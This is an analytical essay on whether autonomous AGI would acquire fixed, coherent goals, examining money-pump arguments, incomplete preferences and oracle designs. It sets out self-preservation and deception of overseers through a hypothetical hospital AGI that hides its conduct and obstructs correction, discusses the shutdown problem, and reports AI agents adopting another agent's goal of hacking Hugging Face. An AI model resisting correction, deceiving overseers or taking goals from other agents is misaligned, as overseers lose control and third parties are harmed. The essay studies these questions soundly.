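# Whether a fully autonomous AGI would settle on fixed goals, and whether an oracle would differ

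## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, not only in a single field such as chess or translation. Since at least the early 2000s, writers on its long-term safety have argued about what an AGI would pursue once nobody was guiding it. Much of that argument depends on two claims.

The fixed-goal claim is that a fully autonomous AGI would become coherent, meaning that all its choices would serve a single goal, and would then protect that goal from change. In *Fully autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig describes the second part, that the goal would be permanent, as the predominant view in the literature on AI's long-term prospects. He attributes it to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, among others. The oracle claim is that a system that only answers questions (an oracle) doesn't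 need to have goals, and is safer for that reason.

Either claim could be true without the other, though people often pair them and treat the oracle as a way to avoid the danger that the fixed-goal claim describes. An AGI left to itself might be muddled and changeable, and an oracle might turn out to have aims, so evidence about one claim doesn't automatically count for or against the other.

The definition of AGI also does not determine whether an AGI would settle on fixed goals, because it describes only performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. For a formal definition, it borrows the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, each with its own rule for giving reward. An agent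 with a high score can pursue almost any goal that someone sets for it, but the score does not show what the agent would pursue if nobody set one.

### Agents, goals and utility

From here on, an agent means a system that chooses actions because of the effects it expects them to have. Mathematicians have no agreed definition, but *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites them to work in the field, gives two starting points for one. The first treats an agent as something that maximises a numerical score. The second comes from theoretical neuroscience and treats an agent as an active predictor, whose beliefs and actions both serve to minimise a quantity called free energy. Both use a policy, written π(a | h), which is a rule (possibly a random one) for picking the next action a given the history h so far. A pocket calculator also has a policy in this sense, so having a policy does not make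 a system an agent.

Engineers use the word more loosely. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties of today's "agentic" systems: they persist over long periods, they decide for themselves when to act, they are goal-directed, and they work in open environments among tools, people and other agents. It also says that these systems' goals are often under-specified or in conflict, which does not quite fit the idea of one clear goal behind every choice.

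A system is goal-directed if it reliably acts to make certain outcomes more likely across varied circumstances. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that moves toward checkmate whatever its opponent does. The program doesn't have to feel a desire to win, and "want" below likewise refers only to a pattern in what a system does. Goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees in both January and April, so it is goal-directed, but only over a very narrow range. It is not an agent, because it has no expectations.

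Goals come in two sorts. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. For the chess program checkmate is final, while keeping its queen is instrumental, and it will give the queen away the moment doing so forces mate. Instrumental goals come and go like this all the time without anything deeper having changed. A fixed goal is a final goal that nothing in the system's own workings will change. (An engineer might still rewrite it from outside, if the system let her.)

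A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory has the agent weight each number by its probability and add up the results. The total is the option's expected utility. Suppose an agent can have an outcome worth 40 for certain, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 50% chance of one worth nothing:

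- sure thing: 1 × 40 = 40
- gamble: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the gamble. The numbers measure how much the agent values the outcomes, and they need not match money, so an agent can maximise expected utility without liking risk. If the numbers were pounds, and the agent valued money by its square root (so that each extra pound counted for less than the one before), the sure £40 would have a utility of about 6.3 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. That agent would take the £40 and still be maximising expected utility.

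So a single choice almost never shows that an agent is irrational. The test is whether the agent's choices are coherent, meaning that together they look as if they maximise the expected value of one utility function. The function doesn't have to be written down anywhere inside the system.

### Consistent now, or constant over time

Coherence is a property of an agent's choices at a given time. Whether the agent will still have the same goal next year is a separate question, though the literature often conflates the two. An agent can be coherent or not, and its goals can persist or change, which gives four cases.

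The chess program is coherent because it scores every position by one rule, and fixed because it plays for checkmate in its thousandth game just as it did in its first.

A person can be coherent while her goal changes. A woman might spend all her spare time and money for ten years on becoming a concert pianist, then lose interest and devote herself just as completely to keeping bees. On any given day, her choices all fit together and serve the goal she has at the time.

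Preferences can also be incoherent but constant. Suppose a commuter always prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the car, and the car to the train. No utility function can describe his preferences, because it would have to give the train a number both higher and lower than the car's. Yet he may have had these preferences for thirty years, and anyone who knows him can predict which he will choose from any two.

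A town council can be both incoherent and changing. Its majority votes may run in the same kind of circle even when each councillor's preferences are orderly, and after every election the members change and the circle runs through different options.

If the fixed-goal claim is right, a fully autonomous AGI would be like the chess program. To support that claim, we need a reason to expect the AGI's choices to fit a consistent set of goals, and a further reason to expect those goals not to change. Even if an argument establishes the first point, the AGI could still be like the pianist, with consistent choices but goals that change.

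The distinction also complicates measurement. If a system prefers A to B in March and B to A in June, it may have been coherent on both dates and changed its goal in between, or it may never have had a settled preference. To tell which, researchers need to ask many questions on each date and check whether that date's answers are consistent with each other before comparing the two dates.

### Two senses of "fully autonomous"

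Totschnig explains that in AI and robotics, an autonomous machine operates without human guidance. A self-driving car counts because it handles situations that nobody prepared for it, whereas a robot on an assembly line can do its delicate work only because people have arranged everything around it. In this usage, the machine's purpose is already settled, and autonomy concerns only how the machine carries it out.

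Philosophers usually mean something stronger by "autonomy". The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and for Kant it meant the capacity to give oneself the law, that is, to choose one's own goal or principle of action. Totschnig gives the example of an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to knowledge or to justice. He reserves the term "full autonomy" for this capacity and argues, against the predominant view, that a general AI could come to have it.

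In the philosophical sense, an agent with a predetermined and immutable goal is not autonomous, so the claim that a fully autonomous AGI would have a fixed goal comes close to contradicting itself. At most, it could mean that the AGI would choose a goal once and then never choose again. In the engineering sense, the claim is an ordinary prediction about a machine that runs unsupervised. Below, "fully autonomous" has the engineering sense unless otherwise noted.

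Existing systems are increasingly autonomous in the engineering sense, but it is much less clear that any is autonomous in Kant's sense. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) states that no software agent at the time set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. According to *Math for AI safety*, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and they got that goal from another AI agent rather than a human. This falls well short of autonomy in Kant's sense, since the agents took the goal from someone else. But it does mean that an autonomous system may at a given moment be pursuing a goal other than the one its developers gave it.

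### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The usual vocabulary for types of advanced AI comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, describes an oracle as a system that only answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Bostrom's remaining type, the tool, is a system not designed to pursue goals.

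A city's water supply can illustrate all of them. An oracle, asked why the pressure is low in the northern districts, answers that a main has cracked. A genie, told to restore the pressure, gets the main repaired and then stops. A sovereign runs the network for years and decides for itself which pipes to replace. A tool might be a simulator that shows an engineer how the water would flow if she closed a given valve.

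Bostrom thinks that genies and sovereigns differ only slightly, and that each of these types could more or less do the work of the others, so they differ mainly in how people would control the system and hardly at all in what it could ultimately achieve. The term "sovereign" also covers more modest systems than it suggests. According to the reading guide, an AI that held an office job and had no ambition to control the world would qualify.

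The oracle claim needs a distinction between oracles and tools, which overlap. An oracle is a system that outputs only answers, and a tool is a system without goals. A calculator is both. But Bostrom also allows for an oracle that is a rational agent with goals of its own, confined to acting through its answers. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on how to control oracles, defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", which still counts answering as a way of acting. The definition of an oracle therefore doesn't establish the oracle claim, which also requires showing that a very capable question-answerer can lack goals and that it would.

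Yudkowsky has denied this, in a passage that the reading guide quotes. He argues that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, because it must plan how to acquire knowledge and pick one good answer out of an enormous space of possible ones. This seems to stretch the word "goal", since a calculator also picks one right answer out of a great many wrong ones without steering anything outside itself. The argument does establish that answering hard questions takes a powerful search for answers, and it is fair to ask whether such a search would stay confined to the question.

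The reading guide sorts Bostrom's types by how goal-directed they are and how much continuing human oversight they have. Generally, the more a person directs a machine, the less the machine has to direct itself. One exception is what the guide calls an autonomous tool, such as a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular science books without trying to bring anything about. Such systems are plausible only for a limited range of tasks, according to the guide. But if they are possible at all, a machine does not need a goal to run without supervision.

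More recent proposals divide a single system into parts instead. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor inside a scaffold. The predictor is a model trained to give the probability of statements or events, and the scaffold is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions such as database searches. Any agency is meant to be in the scaffold, where people can read and audit it. We can't say whether an oracle of this kind has goals until we specify whether "oracle" means the model or the whole system.

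### Why the answer matters

Suppose engineers give an AGI that runs a group of hospitals the goal of shortening the waiting lists, and it finds that the quickest method is to turn patients away. The engineers notice and set out to correct it. If the AGI is coherent and its goal is fixed, it will judge the correction only by that goal, and so as a bad outcome, because the lists will be longer afterwards. It therefore has a reason to hide what it is doing and to obstruct the engineers if it can, even without malice or a built-in instinct for self-preservation.

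An inconsistent system might obstruct the engineers on one occasion and cooperate on the next, and a persuadable one might accept their explanation of what the lists were for. These are only possibilities. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were open to a new goal, and the one they adopted was to carry out an attack. A system that its makers can persuade to drop a bad goal may also be open to harmful goals from other people.

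If a very capable oracle (an AI that answers questions) can work without goals, people could get much of the benefit of advanced AI, such as diagnoses, designs and forecasts, without building anything that has a reason to resist them. If it can't, restricting it to answering questions would limit how it can pursue its goals but not remove them.

### What the evidence can show

The evidence on these questions is of very different kinds, and some of it is mathematical. Theorems about choice prove that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, its choices fit a utility function. They do not establish whether an AGI would meet those conditions. Similarly, formal safety arguments for predictors can show that a system trained in a specified way has no incentive to steer events, provided that the real training matches the specification.

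Philosophical argument can show that something is possible, or that people have misunderstood a concept. Totschnig argues that a fully autonomous AI in the strong sense cannot be ruled out, but he does not suggest that anyone could build one today. An argument like his can refute the claim that goals must stay fixed, but we can't use it to estimate how likely they are to stay fixed.

Experiments study existing AI models, but their results are hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of the right objective as systems grow more capable, since a system with the wrong objective may behave well because doing so is useful to it. Researchers could look inside the model instead, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that both approaches assume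 goals can be listed in advance and then probed for, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, experiments can still do a good deal. For example, researchers can count how often a model's choices contradict one another without first deciding what its goals are, or whether it has any.

Finally, the record of deployed systems shows what companies and users turn question-answering models into when doing so is profitable and convenient, which no theorem or laboratory test can show. But this record has no controls, so when a deployed agent does something alarming, its training, its instructions, the surrounding code and the other agents it dealt with are all possible causes. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

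## What theorems about consistent choice prove

The usual reason to expect a capable AGI to be coherent is that an incoherent agent could be exploited. If an agent's choices don't fit together, someone could offer it a series of trades, each of which it would accept, that together leave it with less than it started with. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump. A very capable agent would presumably avoid this, so it must be coherent. Writers on AI safety call this a coherence argument. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces its use for AI to Omohundro, with further development by Yudkowsky.

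People who make the argument often cite theorems to support it. The theorems are real, but they prove less than the argument needs, and most of the dispute is about how to supply the rest.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the central result in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.) The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

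- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of X and otherwise Z to a lottery with the same chance of Y and otherwise Z.
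- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, and it prefers Y for certain to some other gamble between X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o)

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, and each sum runs over all the possible outcomes.

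Independence is the axiom that people most visibly break. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, discusses the best-known case, which comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Offer people $1 million for certain, or a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Then offer them an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, and many take the second. Writing u(1) for the utility of $1 million, and so on, the two choices imply:

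- first choice: u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)
- second choice: 0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

These contradict each other, so no utility function fits both choices.

But the theorem doesn't show that these people have made a mistake or that they will lose money. It applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, just as Pythagoras' theorem applies only to right triangles, so we need a separate reason to think that an AGI would satisfy all four. Money pumps are supposed to provide one.

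### A money pump for cyclic preferences

Take the commuter from the previous section, who prefers the train (A) to the bus (B), the bus to the car (C), and the car to the train. He has a train ticket, and each of his preferences is strong enough that he will pay £1 to act on it. A trader offers him three swaps:

| Swap | What he now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | the car | £1 |
| C for B | the bus | £2 |
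| B for A | the train | £3 |

He now has the train ticket he started with, but he is £3 poorer. If the trader takes him through the same trades a hundred times, he will lose £300.

This version only works on someone who doesn't foresee the later offers. As Gustafsson points out, an agent that knows all the offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. The commuter knows that if he holds the bus ticket, he will pay to swap it for the train. So accepting the second swap means ending up with the train and £3 less, while refusing it means keeping the car and having paid only £1. He prefers the car to the train, so he refuses. He has made one trade, for something he prefers to what he had, and nobody has exploited him.

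Gustafsson therefore builds a different pump, which works on people who plan ahead. The trader makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. Pay £1 and keep the train ticket.
2. Swap the train for the bus, free.
3. Swap the train for the car, free.

If the third offer came, the commuter would take the car, which he prefers to the train. Knowing this, he would take the bus at the second offer, because refusing it leads to the car and he prefers the bus. So at the first offer he is choosing between paying £1 to take the train and ending up on the bus. He prefers the train even at that price, so he pays, although he knew from the start that he could keep his ticket for free by refusing all three offers.

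The argument assumes that the commuter knows which offers are coming, that he expects to go on choosing sensibly as long as he hasn't already made a mistake, and that at each offer he considers only the options still open. Gustafsson calls this last assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and it matters a great deal below.

Given these assumptions, the pump works against a cycle of any length, so it supports acyclicity, the principle that strict preferences should never run in a circle. But Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and he holds that a set of preferences is irrational everywhere if it leads to trouble in any possible situation, however unlikely. He says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do any harm. Predicting what an AGI will be like requires knowing how likely that harm is, which his argument doesn't establish.

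### Incomplete preferences

Completeness needs an argument, even though it can seem obvious, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose will choose one of them, but that doesn't show that it prefers one or is indifferent.

Suppose a woman can keep her grandfather's violin or his sailing boat, but not both, and she doesn't prefer either. She may be exactly indifferent, as she would be between two £10 notes, or she may be unable to compare them. To find out which, we can offer her £10 with the violin. If she were exactly indifferent, any bonus would make her prefer the violin. If she still has no preference, her preferences are incomplete.

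She prefers the violin with the extra £10 (A) to the violin alone (A-minus), but can't compare the boat (B) with either. No utility function describes these preferences, because it would have to give B the same number as both A and A-minus, yet give A a higher number than A-minus.

She can be money-pumped as well. She starts with A. A trader offers her B in exchange, and since she doesn't prefer A to B, she may accept. Then he offers her A-minus for B, and since she doesn't prefer B to A-minus, she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the violin but not the £10, although she could have kept both.

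The commuter's preferences require him to make each trade, but her preferences only allow her to. She could just as well keep the boat, in which case the trader would only have swapped one heirloom for another. Gustafsson himself finds this simple version implausible as a way to exploit anyone.

### Whether there is a coherence theorem

As Bales notes, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no money pump establishes completeness in the case of AGI. In 2023 Thornley went further and claimed that there are no coherence theorems, by which he meant proofs that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a course of action that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available one.

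Two of the results people usually cite, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem, don't concern losses. Savage's theorem is related to the first but derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, since they identify agents who will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. But they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. For example, they require that the probabilities it gives to an event happening and not happening add up to 1.

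The closest candidate is the Complete Class Theorem, which concerns policies. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Suppose that someone going for a walk scores three policies like this:

| Policy | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Raincoat | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 8 |

The umbrella dominates the raincoat, and no forecast would make the raincoat the best choice. The other two policies are each best under some forecast. If the chance of rain is p, taking neither has an expected score of 8 × (1 − p). This is below the umbrella's 5 when p is more than 3/8, which makes the umbrella the better choice. More generally, according to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero chance.

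This does connect avoiding losses with maximising expected utility, but the theorem takes the scores as given. Its proof treats each policy as a point with its scores as coordinates, so it needs a single number in each cell. Someone who can't compare keeping dry with having both hands free has no such numbers. So the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, and can't be used to show that they must be.

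One reply to Thornley is that money pumps can supply the missing assumptions. If an agent has cyclic preferences, a trader can charge it a penny to go round the cycle. If the agent can't compare two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, since the agent has no reason to object. On this argument, any agent that avoids both traps has complete and transitive preferences, so the Complete Class Theorem applies to it, and the two results together make a coherence theorem.

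Thornley answered that the money pump against cyclic preferences establishes only acyclicity, the requirement that preferences not run in a circle, which is weaker than transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but can't compare A with C. Its preferences are acyclic, but they violate transitivity, which requires it to prefer A to C. Someone might still try to exploit it by offering a choice between A and C. If it picks C, the exploiter charges it a penny to trade C for B and another penny to trade B for A, leaving it two pence worse off than if it had picked A at once. But an agent that knows these offers are coming will foresee this loss and pick A.

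Thornley proposed a policy that blocks the money pump against incomplete preferences. Under this policy, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The woman turns down A when she swaps it for the boat, so she refuses when the trader then offers her A-minus, which is worse than A. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A-minus to the boat.

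Thornley has a short proof that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has passed up X and now faces a choice between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that could see ahead would have taken X rather than be left with two worse options.

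The commuter can't escape as easily. He could resolve to refuse all three of the trader's offers, but at the last one he would have to turn down the car even though he prefers it to the train. The argument against cycles is therefore much stronger than the argument against gaps.

Another objection to Thornley is that a rock can't be exploited either, because it has no preferences, so not being exploitable is no great achievement. Thornley replied that his agent can be as powerful as you like, with preferences about almost everything, and needs only one gap for its preferences to be incomplete. (A rock, he added, could just as well count as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete.)

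I think Thornley is right to object to the word "theorem". A money-pump argument depends on assumptions about how an agent makes a sequence of choices, and someone can reject those assumptions without making a mathematical error. But an argument can be good without being a theorem, so it matters whether anyone can make a better money-pump argument for completeness.

### A pump that forces the loss

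Gustafsson has built one. Suppose that the woman owns the violin, and that neither £10 nor £20 is enough to settle the choice between it and the boat. A trader makes her up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay £10 and keep the violin.
2. Pay £20 and keep the violin.
3. Swap the violin for the boat, free.
4. Swap the violin for the boat and pay £10.

Gustafsson argues that she should also be cautious, meaning she shouldn't pass up a sure thing for a route that might end worse and couldn't end better. We can work out what she does by starting from the fourth offer, where she might go either way because she can't compare the violin with the boat less £10. So at the third offer she should take the boat, since going on might leave her with the boat less £10 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the boat. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between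 the violin less £20 and the boat, and again might go either way. So at the first offer she pays £10 to keep the violin, because going on might leave her with the violin less £20 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the violin less £10. Yet she could have kept the violin for free by refusing every offer.

Thornley's policy blocks this pump at the second and fourth offers. If she reaches the fourth offer, she has already turned down the boat for free, so she won't pay £10 for it. If she reaches the second, she has already turned down paying £10, so she won't pay £20. She therefore has no later payment to guard against and can safely refuse the first offer.

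The disagreement is therefore about whether options that are no longer available should affect a choice. Gustafsson thinks they shouldn't. Once the woman can no longer have an option, he regards her having passed it up as a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad film. He may well be right about rationality, but his view is less convincing as a prediction about machines. A program can easily keep a record of what it has turned down, and an agent with incomplete preferences loses nothing by its own standards if it uses one. The coherence argument assumes that capable agents find ways to avoid losses, and using such a record is one way to do so.

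Bales, however, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AGI's behaviour, though he doesn't develop the point.

### Whether an agent would complete its own preferences

Another argument for completeness doesn't need a hostile trader. John Wentworth originally defended incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?*. He argued that a market of utility-maximising traders can be impossible to exploit without itself maximising any utility function, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences could be thought of as a committee of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retracted this defence in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that such a committee would do better by agreeing to fill in the gaps.

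Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and value the toppings differently:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

From time to time someone offers them a different pizza for the one they have, and they swap only if both want to. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But they disagree about whether anchovy is better than mushroom, and about whether it is better than pepperoni, so as a pair they have no preference in either case. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. They then miss any chance to go on from anchovy to pepperoni. (David would have vetoed that second swap anyway.)

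So they make a deal before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on going from anchovy to pepperoni. One of them might lose out if one kind of offer were much more common than the other, but they can fix this by applying the concessions at random. Suppose that, over a hundred evenings, John's concession would turn ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy, while David's would turn twenty anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. If they toss a coin beforehand to decide whether David's concession applies at all, it will turn ten into pepperoni on average. They can then expect ten fewer mushroom pizzas, ten more pepperoni and the same number of anchovy, a change they both like.

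Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to complete its preferences, whether by contract, by committing in advance or by modifying itself. They acknowledge that their argument treats John and David as far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade, since neither considers what a swap might lead to. They also acknowledge that the two need to have the same expectations about which offers will come.

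Thornley replied in the comments that the loss comes from the veto rule. He proposed another rule, called Caprice, under which an agent doesn't follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. Otherwise, the agent chooses freely. Under this rule, a pair who knew that pepperoni would follow anchovy would accept the anchovy to get to the pepperoni, without deciding how anchovy compares with anything else. Thornley concluded that an agent that sees ahead is under no pressure to change, because it can avoid the loss while keeping the gaps in its preferences, and that the same is true of an agent that doesn't see ahead, because it never finds out that it missed anything.

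Wentworth objected that real agents usually fall in between, because they can think about the future without knowing which trades it will bring. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Thornley answered by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a later pepperoni offer, and the agent would accept it with probability p, then taking anchovy now gives the agent a 0.5 × p chance of ending up with pepperoni, and otherwise anchovy. The agent can compare this lottery with mushroom, and if it prefers neither, neither choice is a mistake.

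I think this answers the objection as far as the agent's own reasoning goes, but Thornley made two concessions that matter for AI. He accepted that an agent following his rule might be indifferent to completing its preferences, so nothing in the rule makes it resist completing them. He also accepted that a far-sighted designer might have reason to give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, and that ordinary training could have the same effect. Training does work a little like such a designer, since it adjusts a system according to how well its behaviour turned out, whether or not the system can see ahead. But this is a reason to expect complete preferences only if the agent is short-sighted and the training offers some kinds of trade more often than others. Thornley showed that if two opposite pumps are equally likely, completing the preferences in either direction leaves the chance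 of a loss at one half.

### Rules that keep the gaps

Thornley's policy is informal. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, worked out a rigorous rule with the same purpose, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent following this rule first discards any available plan that is worse than another available plan. Among those that remain, it avoids any plan that was worse than an alternative it had earlier, and then picks freely.

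Petersen proves that the agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss, and that it never voluntarily accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Both results hold whether the agent knows exactly which choices are coming or only has probabilities for them. They don't require transitivity, only that the agent's preferences never run in a circle that contains a strict preference, counting indifference as a link in the circle. Gustafsson's arguments for that condition don't assume completeness either.

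This leaves the worry that an agent following the rule would gradually lose its gaps in practice, as each choice ruled out others, until it behaved just like a utility maximiser. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it doesn't happen if the agent knows what choices it might face. A hungry and thirsty mule, for example, might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it might set off towards the water tomorrow.

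Some trammelling can occur if the agent faces choices it had never thought of and they include new options. Petersen shows that this trammelling is limited. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups, as it might with violins and boats. However many choices it faces, the agent still picks freely between at least as many options as there are groups. This result assumes transitive preferences and leaves out chance events.

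Wentworth was not persuaded, because he cares about what the agent does after it has picked a plan. From then on it acts as if its preferences were complete, so on his view the trammelling all happens at the start. This matters because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that won't interfere with its own off switch. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down would have no reason to use resources to prevent shutdown. But Wentworth suggests that an agent might protect a plan it has settled on in which nobody presses the switch. Petersen replied that the rule only determines which options the agent is willing to choose between, and that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to keep it from interfering. Petersen had not yet formally combined the rule with those conditions, so the proofs show that an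 agent can keep its preferences incomplete without losing out, but not that it would leave the switch alone.

### Which axioms the arguments support

| Condition | What money pumps show | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity (weaker than transitivity) | An agent with a cycle will knowingly pay for something it could keep for free | The agent knows the offers, reasons backwards and ignores options that have gone |
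| Completeness | A cautious agent with gaps will do the same | As above, so the pump fails if the agent takes account of what it has turned down |
| Transitivity | Further pumps support it | Completeness |
| Independence | Further pumps support it | Completeness |
| Continuity | No sure loss | – |

Money-pump arguments support acyclicity well and the other axioms much less. For continuity, Bales explains, the closest thing to a money pump involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. The agent does get something for each penny, though its behavior may look foolish. Bales suggests that an AGI built to promote wellbeing might behave like this on purpose if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

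All these money pumps also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same during the trades, so they can't show that its goals would stay fixed.

Even predicting that an AGI's preferences would be acyclic requires the further assumption that it would avoid exploitation. Bales doubts this. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles, as it did for the town council in the previous section. Presumably nobody exploits them often enough to matter, or voting has advantages that make up for it. To exploit an AGI's cycles, someone would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. That person could often cheat it more simply with false information or threats, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either.

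Consistency also has disadvantages. Making an AGI satisfy the axioms takes effort that its developers could use to improve it in other ways. It also takes a lot of computation, because fully maximising expected utility is intractable if the agent describes the world in fine enough detail. And an AGI with cyclic preferences might not want to remove the cycle from a successor it was helping to build. To break the cycle, it would have to leave out one of its own preferences, and the successor might then give something up for a swap that the original AGI would consider a change for the worse.

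Bales defends a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation will push an AGI towards maximising expected utility, mostly in the situations it is likely to meet and especially where someone might really exploit it. I think this is about right. Experiments can measure how far this push has gone in existing language models by counting the cycles in their choices. But Bales also points out, as Rohin Shah and others had before him, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so even a perfectly coherent AGI need not pursue anything we would recognise as a goal.

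## Whether consistent choice amounts to pursuing a goal

Suppose the money-pump arguments had succeeded completely, so that every capable AGI would satisfy the axioms. We would then know that some utility function fits its choices. People who worry about AGI usually want to conclude more than this, and their full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A very capable system avoids choices that leave it worse off by its own preferences.
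2. So its choices look as if they maximise the expected value of some utility function.
3. So it pursues a goal in the world.
4. So it seeks things that help with almost any goal, such as money, computing power and its own survival.

In his fairly modest version of the first two steps, Yudkowsky claims that strong optimisation would remove any incoherence simple enough for people to predict. The system might still have flaws, but it would look coherent to us because we couldn't name one in advance, just as a beginner can't say which mistake a grandmaster will make next.

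Most of the debate since 2018 has been about the move from step 2 to step 3.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, attacked that move in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which he wrote in 2018. Take any system whose policy π picks an action a after each history h. Now define a utility function like this:

U(h, a) = 1 if π picks a after h, and 0 otherwise

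For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns the maximum score of 1 to whatever the system does at each step, and a lower score to anything else. Every system therefore maximises at least one utility function.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that just twitches. Suppose a random number generator controls its motors and makes it twitch left, right, right. If we assign a utility of 1 to twitching left at the first moment and 1 to twitching right at each of the next two, the robot gets the maximum total utility of 3.

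This version needs fixing if a run can end early. Suppose the third twitch tips the robot off a table and breaks it. A robot that skipped that twitch would lose one point but could then earn another hundred by twitching as specified for the next hundred moments, so the actual robot would not be getting the highest score it could. We can fix this by scoring whole histories, giving 1 to the history the robot actually produces, including the fall, and 0 to every other history.

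This robot differs from one whose goal is to twitch as much as possible. A very capable robot with that goal might well be dangerous, because it would have a reason to guard its power supply and stop people from dismantling it. The robot on the table does nothing to avoid the fall, and its utility function gives the top score to a history in which it breaks at exactly that moment.

One could object that a twitching robot isn't intelligent. Shah replies that a machine could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about many outcomes, without that model ever affecting what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but step 3 was supposed to follow from rationality alone, without assumptions about what people would build.

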